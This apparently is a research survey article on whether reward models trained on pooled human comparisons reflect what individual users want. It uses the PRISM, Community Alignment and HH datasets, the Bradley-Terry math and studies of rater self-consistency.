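# How well reward models capture what individual users say they want from a language model

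## Preference data, reward models and the individual user

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers build one by asking people to compare responses and training the reward model to predict which response they prefer. They then use its scores to train or steer the language model. Most systems score a response the same way for every user. But people want different things, so a score learned from many people's choices may reflect one user's preferences better than another's. Researchers can measure how well a reward model captures what an individual wants if they know who made each judgement. Most such measurements so far use a few datasets that record this.

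### From comparisons to a trained language model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect people's comparisons of responses and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model writes many responses to sample prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, to distinguish it from the reward model.

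RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on internet text, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly contributes style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Users probably differ most in these areas.

The now-familiar method of training a reward model on human rankings took shape with InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what those customers meant, guided by OpenAI's written instructions. The paper acknowledges that these inferences could differ from what the customers intended.

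OpenAI tested whether its reward models could predict the preferences of contractors they had not been trained on. It split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the preferences of the held-out contractors, against 72.4% for those they had trained on, so they generalized fairly well from one contractor to another. They may not generalize as well to users, because the contractors had all passed the same screening test and worked under the same guidance.

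### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons through a formula that goes by the name of Bradley-Terry. It assigns each response a positive strength p, and takes the chance that a person prefers A to B to be p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the reward, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

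The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Because only differences count, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the reward for another response to the same prompt.

For each comparison in the data, training charges the reward model a loss of

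−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one and grows steadily when it has them the wrong way round. Training searches for the scores that make the average loss as low as possible. In a pooled reward model the average runs over everybody's comparisons together, and nothing in the input tells the model who judged.

Suppose 100 users each compare a short answer with a long answer to the same question. Seventy prefer the short one and thirty the long one. Write d for the reward of the short answer minus the reward of the long one. The average loss is

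0.7 × (−ln σ(d)) + 0.3 × (−ln σ(−d)),

and its minimum lies where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss there is 0.61. Refusing to take sides (d = 0) costs 0.69, and backing the short answer with great confidence (d = 3) costs 0.95, because the thirty dissenters become very expensive. The reward model has therefore learned something true about the population. It is right 70% of the time on average, and for thirty people it is wrong every time.

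### Held-out pairwise accuracy

That 70% is measured in the field's usual way. Researchers set aside some of the comparisons before training, then calculate the share of these unseen pairs in which the reward model scores the user's chosen response higher. Random guessing would score 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) defines the measure as the average, over test pairs, of an indicator that equals 1 when r_u(x, y⁺) > r_u(x, y⁻). Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, and the subscript u marks a personalised reward model, one whose score depends on the user.

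Because the measure averages over users, it can hide a split like the one above, in which seventy people have a perfect reward model and thirty have one that is exactly backwards. It also uses only the sign of the difference, so a reward model with d = 0.01 scores the same 70% as one with d = 0.85 or d = 3.

The policy, by contrast, feels the size of the gap. In the usual formulation, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution is

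π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)),

where π_base is the starting model and β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. Take a starting model that writes short and long answers equally often. With β = 1, the 70/30 reward model produces short answers 70% of the time. With β = 5 the odds become (7/3)^5, about 69 to 1, and the policy writes short answers 98.6% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction is clear enough. A reward model that describes the population accurately can still yield a policy that almost never gives the minority what it wants.

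### What pooling does to disagreement

Pooling preference judgements treats the annotators who supply them as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared standard. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one user prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one. Their preferences cancel out, so the shared reward is roughly equal for both responses and useful to neither user.

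*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on a mixed population ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. With more than two responses, one that is widely acceptable can therefore rank above one that is some people's strong favourite.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which three equally large groups of users want summaries of different lengths. One group strongly favours long summaries (reward 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short). Another strongly favours short summaries, with the same numbers reversed. The third mildly prefers medium (1, against 0 for either of the others). Averaged over the groups, short and long each earn 4/3 and medium earns 1.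 Yet medium wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival, so the pooled reward narrowly ranks it first, and two thirds of the users get a length they care little for. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, the best-known method for training the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, follows the same Borda ranking, which orders responses by their average win rate.

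### Why the data must record who judged

The comparisons alone don't show how badly a pooled score fits individuals. Unlike the 100 users described earlier, a second group of 100 might have no settled tastes, with each person picking the short answer with probability 0.7. Its anonymous record can still be the same, with seventy votes for short and thirty for long, which gives the same pooled reward model and the same 70% accuracy. A reward model fitted to each user could reach 100% accuracy in the first group but would do no better than the pooled model in the second.

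A second comparison of the same kind from each person distinguishes the two populations. Each person's two choices always agree in the first population, but agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in the second. This test requires knowing which choices came from the same person, which is impossible in a dataset without user identifiers. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) calls the missing information "persistent annotator identity", meaning that whatever lies behind one of a person's judgements also lies behind their others.

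Formal results support this. Shirali and colleagues prove that no single Bradley-Terry model can represent a mixture of different Bradley-Terry models, and that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to recover even the average reward across types of user. They also show that pairing each judgement with one other from the same person is enough for an approximate correction.

Much preference data does not meet this requirement. HH, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, holds 169,352 judgements by 115 people and does not record which person made which. Researchers can train a good pooled reward model on HH, but they cannot use the data to test whether that model suits any one of those people.

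### What a score for one user should match

Even when the data identify each user, "what the user wants" can mean several things. It can mean the user's stated preferences, which are general statements such as a survey answer or a standing request to be brief. It can mean the user's judgements of particular responses, which show what they reward in practice. These are usually called revealed preferences, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, prefer "contextual" because economists attach further assumptions to "revealed". It can also mean the judgements the same user would give on another day.

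What users say they want, which responses they prefer, and which they prefer later can all differ. Someone may ask for concise answers, prefer the longer of two replies about a visa application, and choose the shorter one when shown the same pair a month later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, find that users' statements only partly match their ratings, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that preferences drift over time. Held-out pairwise accuracy tests a reward model against judgements of particular responses, typically from the same sitting as the training data, so a high score does not guarantee that the model matches users' stated preferences or their later choices.

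### PRISM

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected between 22 November and 22 December 2023, is the dataset that comes closest to covering both statements and judgements. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including census-matched samples for the United Kingdom and the United States, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The sample is broad by the standards of the field but leans white, Western and educated.

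Participants first completed a survey in which they answered demographic questions, briefly described their own values and rated how important eight attributes of a language model were to them. They rated each attribute by moving a slider from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The software recorded the position as a number from 0 to 100, which participants did not see. Later questions in the task covered seven of the attributes again: values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety and helpfulness. The team left out the eighth, personalisation, because none of the models was personalised. Chen and colleagues calculated that mean importance ranged from 89.6 for helpfulness to 54.2 for reflecting the participant's values. Nearly everyone wants a helpful and factual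 model, so the ratings for those two attributes do little to distinguish users.

The survey also asked people to describe in writing how they wanted a language model to behave. The instruction began "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave" and asked for traits they wanted, content they did not want, and any changes for different settings. The answers average 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, treat them as top-of-mind wishes rather than considered positions, which seems right for a few sentences inside a longer questionnaire.

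After the survey, 1,396 of the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The team asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on a subject that people around them would disagree about. The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four different models answered it. The participant then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 that participants again could not see. Only the top-rated model continued the conversation, generating two replies for rating in each later turn. These two replies tended to resemble each other and to receive closer scores.

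After the conversation, the participant rated how well the winning opening response had performed on the seven attributes, and then how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it ("I chose this response because it was well-written"). They also left free-text comments on the whole conversation. PRISM therefore holds a general statement about an attribute, scores for actual responses, and a reason given afterwards, all from the same person and in matching terms.

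Several features of the design limit what anyone can conclude from it:

- Six conversations are not many. Four ratings yield six pairs, so a participant can supply 36 pairs from opening turns, but all of them hang on six prompts, and a response the person hated loses three pairs at once.
- People wrote their own prompts, so two participants rarely judged the same responses, and a difference in their scores mixes taste with topic.
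- The models had instructions to stay within 50 words. Someone who likes long, thorough answers had little room to show it.
- The responses came from the models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.
- Each person's judgements come from one short task, so the original data cannot show what the same person would have preferred on another day.

### Community Alignment

A newer dataset from Meta eases the first two of these limits. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gathered comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each picked the best of four responses, sometimes to a prompt of their own and sometimes to a fixed one that others also judged. (The figure of 15,000 participants that often accompanies the work belongs to a separate opinion survey in the same five countries.)

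| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | 169,352 |
| People judging | 1,396 | 3,603 | 115 |
| Records who judged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 | Unknown |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 | Unknown |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 1 |

The number of raters in PRISM comes from Kirk and colleagues. The other counts come from Zhang and colleagues, who count each rated turn as one comparison, no matter how many responses it contained.

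Community Alignment also differs in how its responses were generated. In the survey, people in every country differed widely over whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, and over whether they put security or self-expression first. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same prompts tended to give secular and self-expressive answers, and their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Four responses from such models may all lean the same way, in which case a user with other preferences cannot express them by choosing one. For the dataset, the team therefore prompted a single model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values. They also rebuilt PRISM's response sets this way and had a language model label the preferred answers according to a given value. Models fine-tuned towards that value on the rebuilt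 sets won roughly 70–90% of comparisons with the original model, whereas fine-tuning on the old sets had barely beaten it. Studying individual preferences therefore requires both user identifiers and responses that differ in the ways users care about.

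## What people say they want and what they reward

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between people's survey answers about which attributes mattered to them and the reasons they later gave for their choices. Chen and colleagues compared the survey answers with the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 opening-turn responses.

How closely people's ratings match their stated priorities depends on how researchers measure the attributes of each answer. If someone asks for factual answers, a researcher has to decide which of four answers is the most factual before checking whether the person rewarded it. People's priorities have almost no relation to their ratings on one measure, and a clear but small relation on another.

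### What earns a high rating

Chen and colleagues first estimated what makes a response score well, whoever is judging. Their regression has the form

rating = α(conversation) + Σ β_k x_k + model effect + position effect + error,

where x_k is how far the response stands above or below the others in its conversation on feature k, in standard deviations. Each conversation has its own baseline α, so the regression only compares responses that the same person rated for the same prompt. A generous rater or an easy question raises all four scores and changes nothing. The model and position effects allow for the fact that some of the 21 models are better than others, and that a response's place on the screen may matter. The weight β_k is then the number of points, on the 100-point scale, that go with one extra standard deviation of the feature.

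The team computed twelve features from the text of each response, seven of which they designed as proxies for the attributes in the survey. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, for safety they counted warnings and caveats, and for helpfulness they measured how similar the response was to the prompt. The other five features measured things that were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers.

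Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points. Relevance to the prompt was second, at 3.69, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusal language subtracted 2.14 points. Warnings and caveats made almost no difference (0.05 points), although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

The model effects should account for most of any tendency for better models to write longer replies. Length also mattered in later turns, where both replies came from the same model, though its weight fell to 1.84 points.

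These are correlations, and longer responses usually contain more information. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, whereas the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to perceived factuality. So people may have been rewarding information, of which length was the most visible sign. The range of lengths was also narrow. PRISM told its 2023 models to keep responses to 50 words, the median response in this sample had 57, and a length cap cut off about 13% mid-sentence. The preference for longer responses may not hold for responses of several hundred words.

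### Three ways to measure an attribute

To bring in the survey, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary with the person's stated priority. The weight of feature k for person i becomes

β_k + γ_k S_ik,

where S_ik is how important person i called the matching attribute. The number γ_k is a moderation coefficient. It answers the question of whether a person who calls an attribute important gives it more weight. Suppose relevance is worth 3 points to someone who gives helpfulness an average priority. If γ is 0.5, relevance is worth 3.5 points to someone whose priority is one standard deviation higher, and 2.5 to someone whose priority is one lower. If γ is zero, knowing the priority doesn't help at all.

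Nearly everyone rated helpfulness close to 90, so the team mostly used relative priorities, meaning each rating minus the person's average, divided by the spread of their ratings. This excluded the 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same rating.

In the planned test, the mean of the seven coefficients was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. When the researchers shuffled the survey answers among participants 1,000 times, the correct pairing didn't produce a reliably larger mean than the random ones. Helpfulness was a partial exception, because people who called it important gave more weight to relevance. This result remained significant after correction for multiple tests when the researchers used the raw importance ratings.

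A count of capitalised words is a poor proxy for factuality, so this result alone is weak evidence that people have little idea what they reward. The team therefore compared the proxies with two other measures of the same attributes.

| Measure of the attribute | How it is built | Mean coefficient, measured separately | Mean coefficient, all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One feature of the response, chosen by the researchers | 0.08 | 0.00 |
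| Fitted composite | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict what participants perceived | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Model profile | How other participants perceived the model that wrote the response | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The 0.08 differs from the planned test's 0.09 because the two regressions differ slightly. The researchers built the composites and profiles from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each rater's perceptions that the rater's own priorities could predict, so that people who see safety more often because they care about it would not distort the profiles.

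The profile result means that people who put factuality high on their list gave relatively higher ratings to models that strangers had found factual. The profiles may mostly measure general quality, since models that people find factual are usually ones they also find fluent and helpful, and the seven profiles correlate at 0.92 on average. But two checks suggest that general quality doesn't fully explain the result. When the team removed its effect, the mean coefficient fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. The mean was −0.06 when they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute.

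The difference between profiles and proxies held up in every check. The composites lie between the two and are not statistically distinguishable from either. Chen and colleagues added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it is exploratory. The effect is also modest. Even with the best measure, a difference of one standard deviation in stated priority changes the weight by less than a point, while the four scores in a typical conversation span 52 points.

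### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants could bring up length themselves in their comments after each conversation. Text-matching rules flagged 24% of participants as asking at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% as asking for shorter ones. An independent coder confirmed about three quarters of the flagged requests and estimated that the rules caught only about a fifth of all such requests.

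Even this crude measure correlated with the ratings. For each person, the researchers took the share of other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. An increase from 0 to 1 in this difference was associated with a 6.16-point drop in the weight on length. For someone who asked for brevity in one of five other conversations and never asked for more detail, the predicted weight falls by about 1.2 points, from an average of 5.6 to about 4.4. Someone who sometimes asks for shorter answers may therefore still reward longer ones most of the time.

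The relation also held, at 3.50 points, when the team used only comments from earlier conversations to predict later ratings. The seven relative priorities added nothing detectable once the model included the requests. This suggests that asking directly about length would have been more useful than adding another slider for an abstract quality.

There are two reasons for caution. People made these requests in reaction to responses they had just read, so the requests differ from preferences stated in advance. Comments also showed no detectable relation to the weight on length in the same conversation, where one might expect the closest match. This may be because the comments covered the whole conversation, while the ratings analyzed came only from its first turn.

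### Predicting choices

If stated preferences carry information about a person, they should help predict that person's choices. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations. They held out one conversation at a time and predicted how the person had ordered its opening responses. A pooled linear model of the responses' features ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. They then added one kind of information at a time.

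| Change to the pooled linear model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, combined with model profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Feature weights learned from the person's other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
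| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The person's written feedback on other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

None of the four ways of using stated priorities gave a detectable gain. One matched people with similar survey answers, and another added the survey to the better pooled model, which combines many small decision trees and learns directly from pairs. Using the best personal information led to one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, and the interval for that gain isn't adjusted for the dozen comparisons the team made. By comparison, the better pooled model got one more pair right in 90.

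Adding correct information about a person can make predictions less accurate because the model has to estimate more weights from the same data, and errors in those weights can reduce accuracy more than the information improves it. Personal feature weights slightly improved predictions of how high a person's scores would be, but not of how the person ranked the responses.

The contest is a limited test of personalisation because its models used only a dozen computed features, the name of the language model and a rough measure of topic. A neural reward model takes the whole response as input and might detect personal differences that those features don't capture.

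### Real differences that are hard to pin down

Chen and colleagues found that people want different things. They split the variation in each feature's weight into a part that stays the same for each person across conversations and a part that changes between conversations. For five of the twelve features, the stable part was distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple tests. It was largest for length, whose average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 for the stable differences between people, both in units of a person's own spread of ratings. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven consistently prefers shorter responses.

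Yet when the team divided each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights in each, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average. This is less contradictory than it looks. The expected correlation between halves is

r = V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of people's true weights and N is the variance of the error in estimating one person's weight from half of their conversations. Half of a typical PRISM record is three conversations, or about eleven responses. When the researchers simulated data with stable differences as large as those they had estimated, the correlation for length came out at 0.044. That implies an N about 22 times as large as V, so the typical error in one person's estimate is almost five times the typical difference between people.

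A large group can still show that differences exist. For example, suppose half of 1,400 coins land heads 45% of the time and the other half 55%. If each coin is flipped six times, then six times more, the two counts of heads will correlate at only about 0.06, so six flips give very little information about any particular coin. But across all 1,400, the counts vary slightly more than they would if every coin were fair.

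By the same calculation, if error shrinks in proportion to the number of conversations, each half would need roughly 65 conversations for the two estimates of the length weight to correlate at 0.5. That is about 130 conversations per person, far more than the typical participant supplied in PRISM or Community Alignment.

The evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model. For length, the test statistic was 103, and it never exceeded 8 in simulations with no stable differences. A second method, which relies on fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to rule out there being no stable differences in length.

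### Stories and lotteries

Two studies outside PRISM collected more choices from each person, or gave statements a better chance.

For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 readers to answer a survey about their reading habits and tastes and then choose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. Most passages came from human authors and some from language models. Three readers judged each pair and agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team fine-tuned a small language model separately for each reader on 90 pairs and tested it on the other ten, rotating through all 100. It predicted 75.8% of a reader's choices, while the same method predicted 67.7% of the three readers' majority choices.

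The two figures measure accuracy on different targets, one on a reader's own choices and the other on a majority vote, so the eight-point difference between them can't be read as the gain from personalisation. A fair comparison would test a pooled model on each reader's own choices. The 75.8% is also inflated, because the team trained for ten rounds and kept the round with the best accuracy on the test pairs. With ten pairs in a test set, one lucky guess adds ten points to the accuracy. Logistic regression, a simpler method for which the team made no such selection, reached about 62%.

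A language model given only a reader's survey answers predicted 61.4% of choices, the same as when it was given a written profile distilled from 90 of the reader's choices. The best method using the survey and demographics predicted about 63%, compared with the 75.8% reported above. Neither result shows how much the survey contributed, because the team did not run a control that swapped in another reader's survey answers. A general sense of which passages people like could account for much of the accuracy. The survey also asked about plots and rich characters, which a 150-word passage has little room for.

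Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran a cleaner comparison in a simpler setting. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. They could see their earlier choices as they wrote, and they stood to earn more if the AI chose well. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's new choices from different kinds of information:

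| Information given to the AI | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

People's choices were more informative than their written instructions, but the instructions provided about two thirds of the improvement that choices did over no information. Answers to as few as two well-chosen lottery questions were as informative as the instructions. The AI-written instructions suggest that text can convey nearly everything the choices revealed, but people didn't write instructions that complete. Theirs averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

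The written instructions did better than the choices for 28% of participants and worse for 46%. People had little sense of which worked better for them. When they had to pick one source for the AI to use, 56% of those for whom the source mattered picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance.

Lotteries are far simpler than language-model responses, since they have only a few numerical properties and anyone can describe a rule for choosing between them. The gap between what people say they want and what they choose could well be larger when the options are paragraphs of text, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

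### Why statements and ratings differ

The most familiar explanation is that people lack insight into their own judgements. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft, for 750 comparisons in all. Participants ranked urgency as most important, but it had no correlation with their choices, while the effort of writing the email correlated strongly (0.60). A rule based on people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on their behaviour.

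The contrast is weaker than Lai and colleagues suggest. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The zero for urgency is also an average over everyone. If some people want help with urgent emails because time is short, and others insist on writing those themselves because the stakes are high, urgency could matter a great deal to both groups and still average to zero.

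There is also good evidence against poor self-insight as a general explanation. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. For the average person, those reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other people who studied the same choices, with a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the choosers did.

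Conditions in that experiment favoured accurate reports. Participants saw the attributes in a list, knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and reported on choices they had just made. PRISM participants, by contrast, answered general questions in advance and then had to judge for themselves how factual or safe each response was. Still, the experiment shows that people can know their own priorities well when they and the researcher mean the same thing by an attribute.

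That favours the second explanation, a mismatch between what people mean and what researchers measure. In PRISM, the link between priorities and ratings grew stronger as the measure came closer to what people perceive. The reasons participants gave for their choices also fit this explanation. Across the seven attributes, how much participants said an attribute had mattered in a choice was closely associated with how well they thought the response performed on it (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely with the matching text feature (0.03). But participants answered both questions in the same sitting, so some of that agreement may come from similar wording or from explanations they constructed after choosing.

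The third explanation is that model profiles might do better simply because they are more reliable, even if they are no closer to what people mean. A profile averages the perceptions of many raters, which removes much of the noise that remains in a measure of one response. The fitted composites predicted individual perceptions very weakly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12. The profiles also rest only on responses that somebody had already picked as the best of a set. Chen and colleagues propose having independent annotators judge each response for qualities such as factual correctness without seeing the ratings. This would measure each response without relying on averages over models or the raters' own impressions.

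Mismatched measurement probably explains more of the gap in PRISM than poor self-insight does, but the data aren't enough to determine how much of the improvement comes from reliability alone.

What people reward also depends on what they are asking about. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations on controversial subjects than in those on a topic of the user's choice, and it rose with the length of the user's prompt. People also penalized refusals less on controversial subjects. A single slider for "helpfulness" can't capture preferences that change with the question. The stable differences between people in the weight on length barely changed when the team accounted for these shifts.

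But for most features, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. That variation may come partly from people sensibly adjusting to the subject and partly from inconsistency. It's impossible to separate the two in PRISM because nobody rated the same set of responses twice.

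## How consistent one person's preference judgements are

If someone prefers the shorter of two answers today and the longer one next week, no fixed reward model can match both choices. A person's consistency therefore limits how accurately any model can predict their judgements. Researchers have measured this consistency much less often than disagreement between people, because few preference datasets contain repeated judgements of the same item by the same person.

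### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

Annotation projects usually report how often different people agree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of a model trained on the experts' labels.

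Agreement between people doesn't limit a model's accuracy in this way. In the earlier example of 100 users with settled tastes, two randomly chosen users agree only 58% of the time, yet the pooled model is right 70% of the time, and a separate model fitted to each user could always be right.

People can also disagree with one another while each is consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement on overall similarity was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But when annotators rated a pair again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, the new rating was always within one point of the first. This test is lenient, because two random ratings on a five-point scale are that close 52% of the time. Similarity may also be easier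 to judge consistently than preference.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of a pooled reward model and the consistency of the individual user. There is no room if everyone wants the same thing or if each person answers at random. Two of the paper's three datasets have simulated users, who are perfectly consistent by construction. The third, TL;DR, contains human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and nobody knows how consistent its annotators were. A method that does well on simulated users may therefore improve on a pooled model by much less with real users.

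Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9. They base this on a convention for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the questions in a questionnaire correlate, not how often someone repeats a choice. The true figure limits how much personalisation can help. In the TL;DR dataset, the five busiest annotators each matched the majority vote on 81–87% of comparisons. If the best possible model of a person were right 85% of the time, personalisation would add almost nothing there.

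### Ways to test one person

Researchers have five main ways to check whether a person's judgements agree with each other.

| Test | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same item | Only the time | People may remember their first answer, or change their minds |
| Reword the item | The wording | The two versions may not mean quite the same thing |
| Reverse the order | Which response comes first | Without a same-order repeat, position bias looks like ordinary inconsistency |
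| Compare ratings with rankings | The way of answering | People may use a rating scale loosely, or give ties |
| Look for cycles | Nothing, since one session is enough | Even random choices seldom form a cycle |

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied the rewording test to PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters scored the first version 14.9 points higher on average, so some may have seen a real difference between the two.

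The position of responses can create false consistency as well as inconsistency. Someone who always picks the response on the right will repeat every choice if the pairs are shown again in the same positions, and reverse every choice if the positions are swapped. This bias is usually small in people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants after about two years and had them talk with four anonymous models side by side, in random positions. Participants ranked the rightmost model best in 28.6% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

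A cycle occurs when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes counting cycles as a cheap substitute for a retest. Suppose a person's real order is A, B, C, and they follow it with probability p on each pair. Two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles, and their combined probability is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

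Someone whose judgements match their true preference order 85% of the time produces a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in about 13% of triples of responses, while someone who guesses at random produces one in only 25%. A handful of triples without cycles is therefore weak evidence of consistency.

A cycle doesn't prove that a person answered at random either, because they could care about accuracy in one comparison and warmth in the next. The 2020 paper assumes that the person applies the same criteria throughout. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that several coherent orderings can produce cycles when pooled, though its evidence comes from choices made by language models. PRISM can't reveal cycles within a set of responses, because its participants gave each response a number, and numbers always have an order.

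### What the statistics measure

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of repeated items on which a person gives the same answer. It doesn't correct for chance, so someone who guesses between two responses will still repeat half of their choices on average. For ratings, researchers also have to decide how close two scores must be to count as the same.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

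κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is raw agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. If e is 0.5, raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement and chance agreement were both 99.5%, so kappa was zero. The same would happen if one person gave those answers on two passes.

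Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. It equals

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs),

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0. Tau ignores how strongly a person prefers one item to another. It also penalises a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, although the top matters more when the goal is to find the person's favourite.

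A split-half correlation compares estimates from two halves of each person's judgements, as Chen and colleagues did with feature weights in PRISM. It measures how well the data distinguish people from one another, so a low value doesn't show that individuals are inconsistent. If everyone had the same perfectly steady taste, the correlation would be about zero, because people's estimates would differ only through estimation error.

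### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a person has a usual answer to each comparison and gives it with probability p, independently each time. Two answers to the same comparison agree if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so repeat agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)².

The best possible reward model always predicts the usual answer and is right with probability p. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

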